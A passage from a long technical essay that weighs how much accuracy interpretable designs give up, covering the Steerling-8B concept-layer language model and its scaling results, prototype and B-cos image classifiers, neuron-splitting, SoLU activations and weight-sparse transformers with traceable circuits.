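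The labels show which concepts appear in a passage but not where, so during training the model combines its scores for the individual tokens into a probability that each concept appears at least once. If three tokens score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 for a concept, the probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64, and training compares it with the label. Two further penalties train the unnamed part to supply what the true named concepts leave out of *h* and not to repeat what they contain.

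### A residual that restores everything

The three parts always add up to *h*, because the residual is defined as the remainder. In normal use, the output layer therefore receives the same vector it would receive without a concept layer, as Guide Labs notes in an appendix.

This makes the exact explanations less impressive than they sound. Suppose the logit for "Paris" is 10, with 3 points from named concepts, 6 from unnamed ones and 1 from the residual. If a mistake by the concept detectors had changed the named contribution to −2, the residual would have been 6 and the logit still 10. Replacing all 33,732 named scores with random numbers would change the explanations but not the text. The contributions would add up to the logit for any list of concepts, much as random words worked in the image models.

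Guide Labs warns that if most of the prediction came from the residual, the split would be "algebraically exact but practically vacuous". To discourage this, it randomly switches off some of the residual during training, at a rate of 10% at first and 30% later. A forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objected that training on concept labels could make a model look interpretable even if the concepts had no effect on its decisions. The "Paris" example shows how that could happen. A user can still change the output by editing a concept's score while holding the residual fixed, and can calculate the effect on each logit in advance.

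The residual also keeps gaps in the concept list from directly lowering accuracy, because the output layer still gets everything in the hidden state. Any loss of accuracy must arise in training, where the concept layer uses weights and computing time and pushes the model towards hidden states from which the layer can read the concepts.

### Training without the residual

To measure the effect of removing the residual, Guide Labs trained two models with about 1.5 billion weights each, one with a residual and one whose output layer receives only *n* + *u*. On HellaSwag, a test that asks for the most plausible of four continuations, the model with a residual scored about 36% and the other about 31%. Guessing gets 25%, so removing the residual eliminated nearly half of the improvement over guessing. The model without a residual also predicted text worse throughout training. Guide Labs kept the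 residual because it didn't know how this gap would grow in a larger model.

The result is surprising, since the model still had about 100,000 unnamed concepts to represent whatever the named ones missed. One likely reason is that Guide Labs saves memory by building all the unnamed vectors from the same 256 basic directions, although the hidden state in this experiment had 2,304 dimensions. The unnamed part can therefore vary in only 256 independent ways, however many concepts it contains. The named part adds more ways to vary, but only through its labelled concepts. A less compressed design might lose less. In a separate comparison, storing the unnamed vectors in full raised the concept layer's share of the logits from about 80% to 90%.

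Two earlier results seem to conflict with this experiment. The design that Ismail and colleagues described in December 2025 had no residual, yet its benchmark results nearly matched those of ordinary models. Their post mentions no compression of the unnamed concepts, which may explain the difference. Guide Labs' February announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. But that model had learned with a residual in place. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* points out that this design lets the training signal flow straight from the output back to the first layer. The residual may therefore matter more for learning than for the finished model's predictions.

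### The scaling test

The 2026 technical report tests Ismail and colleagues' claim that interpretability imposes a fixed penalty by comparing four families of models: left-to-right and diffusion models, each with and without the concept layer. For each family, Guide Labs chose four computing budgets and trained four to six sizes of model at each one. It trained the larger models on less text so that the total computing stayed about the same. It then estimated the lowest loss possible at each budget.

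The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token, so lower is better. For diffusion models, Guide Labs computes it on the hidden tokens. It fitted a power law to the best losses,

*L* = *a*·*C*^α,

where *C* is the computing budget and a more negative α means that the loss falls faster. It also fitted a curve that levels off at a floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited text and an unlimited model. The brackets give 90% intervals.

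| Family | Exponent α | Estimated floor |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Left-to-right with concepts | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 1.19 (0.61 to 1.36) |
| Diffusion | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 (−0.074 to −0.070) | 1.94 (1.00 to 2.10) |

Guide Labs concludes that the concept layer shifts the exponents by a "small, fixed per-backbone offset". The offset is fixed partly because the method gives each family of models only one exponent. A constant difference between exponents also doesn't mean a constant difference in loss. The concept models are catching up, because their loss falls faster as compute grows. Ten times the compute lowers the loss of left-to-right models by 12.9% without concepts and 14.9% with them, and that of diffusion models by 11.5% without concepts and 15.3% with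 them.

Guide Labs shows the loss gap at equal computing only in charts, and the December post calls it "a modest constant penalty". If a left-to-right concept model had a 5% higher loss at 10¹⁹ operations, the exponents imply that the gap would shrink to 2.6% at 10²⁰ and 0.3% at 10²¹, after which the concept model would have the lower loss.

That is probably too optimistic, and Guide Labs explains why. The concept list is the same length for every model, so it takes up a larger share of the small ones. The smallest model has 9.2 million weights in its main layers and 73.6 million in its concept layer. Small concept models waste much of their computation on a list they can't use well, which raises their losses and makes the fitted curve too steep. Without this effect the curve would be flatter, but these fits can't show whether it would run parallel to the ordinary models' curve, as the fixed-tax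 claim requires, or be flatter still, in which case the gap would grow.

The estimated floors are another warning sign. The floor should mostly reflect how unpredictable the text is, which a concept layer doesn't change. Yet the estimates fall by about 0.7 in both pairs, and for the left-to-right models the intervals don't overlap. The intervals account for noise around the curves but not for a handicap that changes their shape.

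The exponent for how fast the best model size grows with the amount of computing changes substantially, rising from 0.53 to 0.62 in the left-to-right pair and falling from 0.63 to 0.50 in the diffusion pair. Guide Labs also calls the changes in the best model size small. The 0.50 figure is uncertain because the technical report's tables give 0.503 for the diffusion concept models, but the text of an appendix gives 0.686.

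The direct comparison also covers a narrow range of computing budgets. The budgets of the models with and without concepts overlap only from 10¹⁹ to about 10²⁰ operations, although Guide Labs speaks of three orders of magnitude. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²² operations, about 250 times the largest budget in the concept models' test, and the technical report includes no ordinary model of that size trained on the same text.

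Steerling's own loss gives some idea of how the concept curve continues. The simple power law predicted a loss of 2.25 and the curve with a floor predicted 2.61, but the actual loss was 2.72. This supports Guide Labs' warning that the fitted exponent is too steep. It doesn't show what loss an ordinary model would have reached, so we can't tell from it whether the gap is constant. The December post offers some evidence that the drop in accuracy is small. It compared three sizes of each type of model, all trained on the same data, and the accuracy gap on five benchmarks was small at every size, especially the larger ones.

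### The finished model

Guide Labs compared Steerling with six open models of similar size, each trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing. Over seven benchmarks, Steerling averages 51.6% and the six others 57.8%. The difference is 6.2 percentage points, or about 11% of the others' score, which Guide Labs rounds to "within approximately 10%". The averages depend heavily on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems:

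| Model | All seven tests | GSM8K | Other six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6% | 44.4% | 52.9% |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2% | 13.1% | 54.0% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3% | 17.4% | 54.6% |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0% | 48.7% | 61.9% |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4% | 46.4% | 62.8% |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8% | 70.3% | 60.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3% | 67.5% | 67.3% |

Steerling beats LLaMA2 and DeepSeek overall only because of GSM8K, and it comes last on the other six tests. Guide Labs had found that the model was weak at mathematics after the main training run, so it trained the model on another 150 billion tokens, including about 16 billion of mathematics. Its GSM8K score rose from 14.0% to 44.4%. The strongest models of late 2026 perform far better than every model in this table.

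These figures don't show how much accuracy Steerling loses because of its concept layer, since the other models used more computing power and different training text, and mistakes unrelated to concepts also hurt Steerling. Guide Labs had hidden more and more of each text as training went on, which had worked slightly better in small tests. In the full run, the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, peaked around the midpoint and then fell by about a quarter. The extra training raised it from 29.8% to 46.4%, still well below the 64% to 66% of the four strongest rivals. Only a comparison with an ordinary model trained in the same way could show how much of Steerling's deficit comes from its concepts.

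### How much the named concepts contribute

Guide Labs attributes 87.6% of Steerling's output to the concept layer. For each prediction, it ignores the signs of the three contributions to the logit and computes

(|*n*·*W*| + |*u*·*W*|) / (|*n*·*W*| + |*u*·*W*| + |*r*·*W*|),

then averages the result. The named and unnamed concepts are lumped together, and the technical report gives no separate figure for the named ones. If the named concepts contributed 0.1 points to a logit, the unnamed ones 6.9 and the residual 1, the measure would be 87.5%, although the named share would be barely 1%. The true share could be much larger, but the 87.6% doesn't tell us.

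I expect the unnamed part to be large, because Guide Labs trains it to reproduce everything in the hidden state that the true named concepts leave out. Guide Labs defines a concept as an internal value paired with a description that people can understand. The unnamed concepts start without a description, though someone may be able to find one later, so counting them as an explanation is generous by that definition.

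The measure can also mislead because it ignores signs. If the named concepts add 6 points, the unnamed ones subtract 6 and the residual adds 2, the concept layer's share is 86%, even though the concepts cancel out and the logit equals the residual's contribution. The measure also includes points that a concept adds equally to every token, which don't change any probability.

Guide Labs' test in February removed only the residual. Switching off the unnamed concepts as well would be more informative, because it would show how much accuracy the named concepts support alone. The company reports that Steerling detects its named concepts with an AUC of 0.962, but that figure doesn't measure how much the model uses them to choose words.

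### Does interpretability improve with scale?

Guide Labs makes the stronger claim that its models become more interpretable as they grow. It fitted curves for four measures on small models and used them to predict Steerling-8B:

| Measure | Prediction | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Error in detecting named concepts (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Overlap between named and unnamed parts (lower is better) | 2.19 | 1.55 |
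| Concept layer's share of the logits | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Match between a concept's name and the words it promotes (1 to 5) | 3.87 | 3.77 |

All four measures improved with more computing in both types of model. In August, Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) separated the effects of model size and the amount of training text. Larger models detected concepts better and kept the named and unnamed parts more distinct. More training text improved the match between names and words. The amount of computing alone explained 49% to 75% of the variation between models, while model size and the amount of text together explained 62% to 94%.

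The first two measures are less surprising than Guide Labs suggests, since training directly minimises both. The third counts unnamed concepts. The fourth is the best evidence, because the main training run never specifies which words belong to a concept. A language model graded how well the words matched the concept, and the score of 3.77 is close to the grade for words that "mostly represent the concept". But a concept can promote the right words and still contribute little to most decisions. None of the four measures tests whether people understand a larger model's decisions better.

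Other results from the company are more mixed. In December, Ismail and colleagues had measured concept detection by AUC instead of the later error measure and found that it stayed flat as models grew. During Steerling's main training run, the detection error fell early on, then rose slowly, and the overlap between named and unnamed parts rose sharply in the final third. Guide Labs attributes this to how much of the text was hidden and to the model's growing reliance on its own concept scores instead of the true labels. The extra training lowered the overlap from 1.91 to 1.55. The small trial runs had shown none of these problems, so they didn't predict everything that mattered for interpretability at scale.

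### Using the concepts to change the output

Named concepts would be useful if people could control the model through them. To steer Steerling towards a concept, Guide Labs adds that concept's vector to the hidden state in many of the model's layers. After the main training run, about a third of the concepts Guide Labs tested never became active, however strongly it steered towards them. The company then trained the model to respond to steering. In a smaller trial, this training had left benchmark scores almost unchanged.

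A language model judged the results for 72 random concepts, giving up to 2 points for expressing the concept and up to 2 for writing quality. When steered, the finished model scored 1.25 for the concept and 1.06 for writing. Guide Labs tried describing the concept in the prompt only on the earlier version, which scored 0.91 and 1.59. Steering expressed the concept more strongly but produced worse text, and the combined scores were almost equal.

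A single direction also may not always represent a single concept. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found a vector that steered ordinary language models towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly he applied it. He also found pairs of vectors that each steered towards one task but together steered towards an unrelated one. He didn't test Steerling, whose concept scores add up linearly at the output. But Guide Labs steers in earlier layers, where the model can still transform the added vector in complicated ways.

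Few outside tests of Steerling exist. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) included it in a study of whether people can correct a language model's errors by changing its internal values. For Steerling, this meant replacing predicted concept scores with chosen ones. The paper concludes overall that such methods can't correct the errors, even when the model represents the relevant information almost perfectly. It treats Steerling's concept list as medical, but the list also covers law, technology, philosophy and much else, so the study may not be a fair test of what a specialised list could do.

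### Other language models with concept layers

Steerling's mixture of named and unnamed information is common in this field. In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) survey several designs and describe a possible "alignment tax", meaning that forcing a model's internal values to match human concepts may limit what it can express. They count designs with side channels for unnamed information as interpretable, but say these designs give up some faithfulness to gain capability.

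One such design is CB-LLM, from 2025, which adds an unnamed path alongside its concepts. It uses adversarial training to remove information about the named concepts from that path, an aim shared by Zabounidis and colleagues in their work on image models. Steerling's penalty on overlap has a similar purpose but detects only linear relationships. CB-LLM's concept lists are also much narrower than Steerling's. Guide Labs notes that the lists for news articles cover categories such as sport and business.

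CoCoMix takes its concepts from a sparse autoencoder instead of human labels, so it doesn't need a list of concept names. It learns to predict these concepts along with the next token and mixes them back into its hidden states. However, the explanations are only as good as the autoencoder's concepts.

The Backpack language model, from 2023, gives each word several fixed vectors, which can come to represent different senses, and computes its output as a weighted sum of the vectors for the words in the context. It has no named concepts. Unlike Steerling, it also has no remainder that restores a full hidden state, so changing a sense vector changes what the output layer receives. But a weighted sum may not capture meanings that depend on how senses interact, and the network that computes the weights remains opaque.

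Gao and colleagues report that researchers have tested most interpretable language models only at small or moderate scale. Steerling is much larger, but it also uses a residual and unnamed concepts, so it does not show how well a model of that size would work if it had to predict words using only named concepts.

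## Image classifiers made interpretable without a list of concepts

Concept bottlenecks and Steerling's concept layer both depend on a list of concepts, which may be incomplete. Some image classifiers have no such list. Their designers let the network learn which properties to detect but restrict how it combines the evidence, so that a person can trace the score for "cat" to parts of the picture. If such a network is less accurate than an opaque one, the cause must be the restriction itself or the difficulty of training under it.

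### Adding up evidence from small patches

*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduced BagNet, the simplest of these designs. The bird audit used it to narrow its detectors' view. BagNet is a version of ResNet-50, a standard image network, that computes each final feature vector from one small patch of the image. A linear layer turns each patch's vector into a score for every class, and the network averages these scores over all patches. No patch affects another patch's score, so a heatmap of the scores shows exactly how much each part of the image contributed.

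BagNet is an additive model like those for tables, but it adds up evidence from image patches instead of columns. It has the same weakness, because it can't use combinations of distant parts. BagNet would give a picture of five loose wheels a higher score for "bicycle" than a photograph of a real bicycle, because it doesn't account for whether the wheels appear with a frame and a saddle.

Brendel and Bethge tested BagNet on ImageNet and counted an answer as correct if the right class was among the five with the highest scores. BagNet was right 80.5% of the time with patches of 17 by 17 pixels and 87.6% with patches of 33 by 33. The opaque network VGG-16 got 90.1%, and an ordinary ResNet-50 gets about 93%. Most of the loss probably comes from the missing context, since accuracy rises with patch size and BagNet is otherwise similar to ResNet-50, though it has somewhat fewer weights because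 it uses smaller filters to limit its view. BagNet is also slower, processing about 155 pictures per second against 570 for ResNet-50.

The heatmaps show that BagNet sometimes reaches the correct answer for a poor reason. It often recognises a tench, a large fish, by the fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. It also mistook a cleaver for a Granny Smith apple because of the edges of some sliced cucumber in the picture.

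Opaque networks seem to rely on parts of the picture similar to those BagNet uses. When Brendel and Bethge masked the 100 small squares that BagNet's heatmap ranked highest, ResNet-50's average probability for its leading class fell to 0.29. Masking the squares ranked highest by the best of four standard explanation methods, applied to ResNet-50 itself, lowered it only to 0.38.

### Comparing image parts with stored examples

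ProtoPNet, which Chen, Rudin and colleagues introduced in 2019, classifies a picture by comparing its parts with stored examples, called prototypes. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) illustrates the method with two species of penguin and five prototypes, including each species' beak. The model makes a prediction in four steps:

1. An image network computes a feature vector for each position in the picture.
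2. The model measures how similar each vector is to each prototype, which is also a vector.
3. For each prototype, it keeps only the highest similarity, such as 8 for the royal penguin's beak.
4. A linear layer turns these values into a score for each species.

The user sees the matching part of the picture next to the prototype, as a reason of the form "this looks like that".

*Personalized Interpretability* (2025) reports that the original ProtoPNet got 79.2% of the bird photographs right and a later version, ProtoPool, got 85.5%. An opaque ResNet-50 gets 84.5%. These figures come from different studies, so a difference of one point means little. Prototype models had more trouble with ImageNet, where one of them, InfoDisent, lost 13 points when it used ResNet-50.

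Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues narrowed this gap in *ProtoQuant* (2026). They left the image network unchanged and learned a codebook of prototype vectors, about ten per class, that approximate the network's features. They then trained a layer that adds up the prototypes' match scores, using no negative weights.

| Data | Image network | Opaque | With prototypes | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
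| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 80.9% | 77.9% | 3.0 |
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-Large | 84.1% | 82.9% | 1.3 |
| ImageNet | ViT-B/16 | 80.7% | 80.1% | 0.6 |
| Birds | ResNet-50 | 84.5% | 82.5% | 2.0 |
| Birds | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 88.4% | 87.6% | 0.8 |
| Birds | DeiT-Small | 86.9% | 86.9% | 0.0 |

ViT-B/16 and DeiT-Small are vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches. The usual version of ViT-B/16 is 81.1% accurate, so its loss in accuracy would be 0.9 points.

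These losses are small partly because each class can use many prototypes. When Janusz and colleagues limited each bird species to its ten most important prototypes, ConvNeXt-Tiny's accuracy fell from 87.8% to 67.2%. Further training under this limit raised it to 86.1%, 2.3 points below the opaque network. The size of the codebook mattered much less, and accuracy was about the same with 4,000 prototypes as with 128,000. On birds, then, accuracy falls mainly because the explanation is kept short, and training can recover most of the loss.

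*DINO-QPM* (Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn, 2026) goes further and allows each class only five features from a shared set of 50, all with equal weight. The features come from DINOv2, an image network trained without labels, and have no names, but a user can see where in the picture each one is active. Brewer's blackbird and the rusty blackbird share four of their five features. The fifth feature for Brewer's blackbird is active on the beak, which ornithologists also use to identify the species.

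Zimmermann and colleagues report that their model is more accurate than a linear probe on DINOv2. But their model also has a small trainable network between DINOv2 and the features, so this comparison doesn't show whether the limit of five features reduces accuracy. A fairer opaque baseline would have the same extra network without the limit.

### Units that respond to aligned inputs

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele took another approach in *B-cos Networks* (2022), which restricts every unit of the network. The weighted sum in an ordinary unit can be high because the inputs *x* match the pattern of the weights *w*, or merely because the inputs are large. A B-cos unit instead computes

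|cos(*x*, *w*)|^(*B*−1) · (*ŵ*·*x*),

where *ŵ* is *w* scaled to length 1. The cosine is 1 if the inputs and weights point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. With *B* = 2, a cosine of 0.9 produces 81% of the highest possible output and a cosine of 0.3 produces only 9%. To give the right class a high score, training therefore has to align the weights with patterns that occur in pictures of that class.

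B-cos units also have no constant term. For any one image, the whole network then reduces to a weighted sum of the pixel values, *W*(*x*)·*x*, and the pixels' contributions add up exactly to the class score. Many ordinary networks can be rewritten in nearly the same way, but *B-cos GNNs* (2026) points out that their weights generally don't align with the input, so a picture of the weights is hard to interpret.

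These contributions are exact only for the unaltered picture, because *W*(*x*) changes with the picture. For example, a unit with weights 0.6 and 0.8 and inputs 3 and 4 has a cosine of 1 and an output of 5, to which the inputs contribute 1.8 and 3.2. Setting the second input to 0 lowers the cosine to 0.6 and the output to 1.08. The output drops by 3.92 rather than 3.2 because the first input's contribution also falls. In a BagNet, by contrast, removing one patch doesn't change the contributions of distant patches.

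Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *B-cosification*, converted twelve opaque ImageNet classifiers into B-cos networks by removing the constant terms, setting *B* to 2 and continuing the training. The table shows six of them:

| Network | Opaque | B-cos from scratch | B-cos by conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original training | 76.1% | 75.9% | 76.5% |
| ResNet-50, longer training | 80.9% | 75.9% | 77.3% |
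| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.6% | 76.3% |
| ViT-Ti (smallest transformer) | 70.3% | 60.0% | 69.3% |
| ViT-B | 75.3% | 74.4% | 75.3% |
| ViT-L | 75.8% | 75.1% | 75.5% |

On average, the twelve converted networks are only 0.1 percentage points less accurate than the opaque originals, and five are more accurate. But the converted networks got up to 90 more passes through the training pictures than the originals did. Training the opaque ResNet-50 for longer, on more varied versions of the pictures, raised its accuracy from 76.1% to 80.9%, which is 3.6 points above the best converted ResNet-50 in the table.

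Removing the constant terms doesn't seem to cause the loss. On the smaller ResNet-18, Arya and colleagues got 71.5% without them and 71.2% with them. Some of the loss comes from the difficulty of training. The smallest transformer loses 10.3 points when trained as a B-cos network from scratch but only 1.0 when converted, so accurate B-cos versions exist that ordinary training doesn't find. (The two versions differ in a few details, such as their activation functions, so this isn't a perfect comparison.)

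To test the explanations, Arya and colleagues arranged pictures of different classes in a grid and measured how much of the explanation for a class fell on the right picture. The score for ResNet-18 rose from 21% before conversion to 88% after it.

### Splitting neurons without changing the network

All three designs replace or retrain part of the classifier. In *Interpretability Without Tradeoffs*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) leave the classifier's calculations intact and try to make its neurons easier to understand. In the abstract, they promise interpretability "(almost) without a tradeoff". They call the method *DUNE* in a revised version of the paper.

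The method deals with neurons that respond to several unrelated things, such as dogs, violins and oceans. For each neuron, it works as follows:

1. Collect the parts of pictures that activate the neuron most strongly.
2. For each part, calculate how much each neuron in the previous layer contributed.
3. Group the parts with similar contributions. Parts showing dogs should form one group and parts showing violins another.
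4. Replace the neuron with one subunit per group. Each incoming connection goes to the subunit or subunits whose groups use it most, or is split equally if no group stands out.
5. Add the subunits together before the next layer.

Suppose a neuron has incoming weights of 2, 3 and 1. The first connection matters mainly for dogs, the second for violins and the third for both. The dog subunit gets weights of 2, 0 and 0.5, and the violin subunit gets 0, 3 and 0.5. If the inputs are 1, 0 and 1, the subunits produce 2.5 and 0.5, which add up to 3, the same as the original neuron's output.

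Bağcı and colleagues tested this on the last layer of DINOv2, using about eight times as many subunits as neurons. They measured a unit's coherence by taking the 100 pictures that activate it most and checking how similar they are to each other in the network's own feature space.

| Units | Coherence | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 36.2 | 84.3% |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 84.3% |
| Best sparse autoencoder on coherence | 56.9 | 82.9% |
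| Principal components, all kept | 23.4 | 84.3% |

The last row shows that preserving accuracy is easy. Principal component analysis describes the same features in new coordinates, which loses no accuracy but makes the units less coherent. DUNE's achievement is making the units more coherent. Having more units doesn't fully explain this gain, because splitting the weights into random groups worked much worse. Three AI models that compared units also rated DUNE's units above the original neurons, although they ranked one less accurate method above DUNE.

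The subunits can also help people control a network. Bağcı and colleagues took a model that writes captions and switched off the subunits for an object, such as a cake. The best setting removed the object from 69% of captions and kept 56% of the other objects, compared with 55% and 41% at the best setting for the original neurons.

I don't think this refutes the idea that interpretability reduces accuracy. DUNE adds the subunits back together before the next layer, so the rest of the network receives the same numbers as before and is just as opaque. A user learns what some units respond to but can't follow how the network reaches its answer. In this respect, DUNE resembles a post-hoc explanation.

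DUNE also has other drawbacks. Many subunits are active at once, some with negative values, and subunits of different neurons can represent the same thing. Running the network takes about 17% longer. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) proves that a sparse autoencoder with single-meaning units can match the reconstruction quality of one with mixed units only by being less efficient. The theorem doesn't cover DUNE, but DUNE's extra units make it less efficient in a similar way.

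### Explanations that mislead

Prototype networks attract the most criticism, because a network can treat two image parts as similar for reasons no person would recognise. Brendel and Bethge made this objection in 2019. Zimmermann and colleagues call the interpretability of these models "deceiving". One bird prototype in *Personalized Interpretability* responded to both heads and wings.

Janusz and colleagues report purity as a measure of this problem. It is high if a prototype consistently matches the same body part. ProtoPNet scores 0.46, ProtoQuant 0.47 and ProtoTree, another successor, only 0.14. PIP-Net reaches 0.93, partly because it uses a finer grid of positions. But with ConvNeXt-Tiny it loses 4.1 points of accuracy on birds, compared with 0.8 for ProtoQuant. Making prototypes more consistent may therefore reduce accuracy further, though the two models differ in too many ways to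 be sure.

The highlighted part of the picture can be misleading too. In most prototype networks, a feature vector can depend on much of the picture, while in BagNet it depends only on a small patch. When the pictures were changed slightly in a test, ProtoPNet's accuracy fell from 76.4% to 68.2%. ProtoQuant with a transformer lost only 0.35 percentage points, but the locations of its matches shifted about as much as in older models. Janusz and colleagues attribute these shifts to the methods for displaying the locations, but a user who trusts the highlighted area can be misled whatever the cause.

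Even accurate matches may not explain the decision. In the penguin example, the model finds a royal penguin's beak and what seems to be an emperor penguin's neck patch. An explanation that shows only the strongest match leaves out weaker ones needed to justify the answer.

User studies can check whether people find such units meaningful. *FaCT* (2025) showed 38 people the ten pictures that most activated each of a set of units, including some from B-cos networks. But someone may recognise what the pictures have in common and still be unable to predict the network's mistakes.

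B-cos explanations account exactly for the score, but they may not match what an expert would point to. *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (2025) compared explanations with annotated regions of X-rays. The overlap, measured as the shared area divided by the combined area, was 1.6% for a B-cos network's own explanations and 15.6% for Grad-CAM, a common post-hoc method, on an ordinary network. Changes to the B-cos design that reduce visual artefacts raised the overlap to at most 4.6%. Grad-CAM highlights broad areas, which favours it on this measure. On a measure of precision, the two were close, at 13.2% and 14.1%. A doctor may still find the B-cos explanation harder to use than Grad-CAM's approximate one.

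## Transformers with few connections: paying for readable circuits in compute

Designers can also restrict a language model without giving it a list of concepts, much as BagNet and B-cos networks restrict an image classifier. A 2022 attempt changed a single function inside the model, and a 2025 attempt removed nearly all of the model's connections. The 2025 models contain some mechanisms that a person can follow from input to output. Their drawback is easier to express as extra computing than as lost accuracy, because they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models that perform equally well.

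### Why single neurons are hard to read

The transformer, the standard design for language models, alternates two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information from earlier words to later ones, and feedforward layers process each position separately. Many neurons in the feedforward layers respond to several unrelated things, like the neurons that DUNE splits in image networks, so researchers can't start by listing the one thing each neuron detects. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found this mixing especially severe in language models.

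The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a pattern across several of them. Suppose two neurons have to represent three features, with these patterns:

- A is (1, 0)
- B is (−0.5, 0.87)
- C is (−0.5, −0.87).

A later layer can test for a feature by multiplying each neuron's value by the matching number in the feature's pattern and adding the products. If only A is present, the test for A gives 1 and the tests for B and C each give −0.5, so a layer that ignores negative numbers correctly detects only A. If A and B are both present, their tests each give 0.5 and C's gives −1, so the layer still detects the right features, but with a weaker signal. If all three are present, the patterns cancel out and the layer can't detect any of them. The scheme therefore works well when features are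 rare, but neither neuron represents a single feature.

If the hypothesis is right, mixing lets a small network do the work of a larger one. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) cites theoretical results suggesting that a feedforward layer of width *d* can compute with up to about *d*² features, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a width of 4,000, that would be about 16 million features. Giving each feature its own neuron would mean losing most of them or building a much wider layer.

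Single neurons may be more useful for explaining a model than this suggests. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that an ordinary language model's computation can be described as sparsely with its neurons as with the features that sparse autoencoders extract. But a short list of neurons is a good explanation only if people can understand those neurons.

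### Changing the activation function

Elhage and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, tried to discourage mixing by replacing the nonlinear function in the feedforward layers with a softmax linear unit (SoLU):

SoLU(*x*) = *x* · softmax(*x*).

Here *x* is the list of the neurons' inputs. Softmax turns this list into positive shares that add up to 1, with the largest inputs getting most of the total. If one of four neurons has an input of 4 and the others 0, the first neuron's output is about 4. If all four have an input of 1, each output is only 0.25. A feature concentrated on one neuron therefore keeps almost its full size, while one spread over many neurons shrinks.

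Used alone, SoLU made models perform as if they were 30% to 50% smaller, with larger models affected more. Elhage and colleagues removed this loss by following SoLU with layer normalisation, which rescales the outputs to a standard size. With both steps, models of up to 50 billion weights performed like ordinary models at most 5% larger or smaller.

To measure readability, some of the researchers read text that strongly activated each neuron, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron and counted it as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. The share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to 60% in models with up to 40 layers. In the largest model, with 64 layers, it rose only from 33% to 42%.

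The recovered performance is a reason to suspect that the network still mixes features. If a network mixes features because it has more useful features than neurons, a network of the same size without mixing should perform worse. If it performs equally well, either the original network wasted some of its capacity or the new one still mixes features in a way that is harder to see. The original may have wasted capacity, since training doesn't always find the best model.

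Elhage and colleagues found evidence for the second. SoLU shrinks a feature that is spread over many neurons, but the normalisation step can enlarge it again. They examined about a thousand activations of a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". After normalisation, its weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text. This check was informal, and the person sorting the examples knew which were which. The researchers also became more pessimistic about their readability score later, because a neuron can have one clear meaning when strongly active and several when weakly active. The score measured the strong activations, which SoLU cleans up, and missed the weak ones, where other features may remain.

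In their November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues describe this as "smuggling" by layer normalisation. They suggest that restricting one part of a network may not remove the incentive to mix features, and give this as a reason to restrict the whole network.

### Forcing most weights to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code and restricted the connections throughout each network. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They tightened the limit gradually, usually over the first half of training, until the sparsest models had only about one nonzero weight in 1,000. A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few entries of the hidden state, so spreading a feature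 over many neurons uses up scarce connections.

They then tested whether the models' behaviour was easier to take apart. They wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations, such as closing a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they looked for a circuit, the smallest part of the model that can still do it:

1. Attach a switch to every node. A node is a neuron, a channel in an attention layer, or a place where a layer reads or writes one entry of the hidden state.
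2. When a switch is off, freeze its node at the node's average value on the training text, so that it carries no information about the current input.
3. Train the switches to minimise the error on the task plus a penalty for every node left on.
4. Choose the smallest set of nodes that reaches a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

The size of a circuit is the number of its edges, the nonzero weights that connect its nodes. Averaged over the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model (an ordinary one, with almost no weights at zero) with the same loss on the training text. Gao and colleagues also ran the reverse test, freezing only the nodes in the circuit, and performance on the task collapsed.

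The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In an early layer, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. When the quoted text is about to end, an attention layer uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal from it. The copied signal determines which mark the model writes. The circuit's four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the model and use 9 of them for this task, so they may also have other functions.

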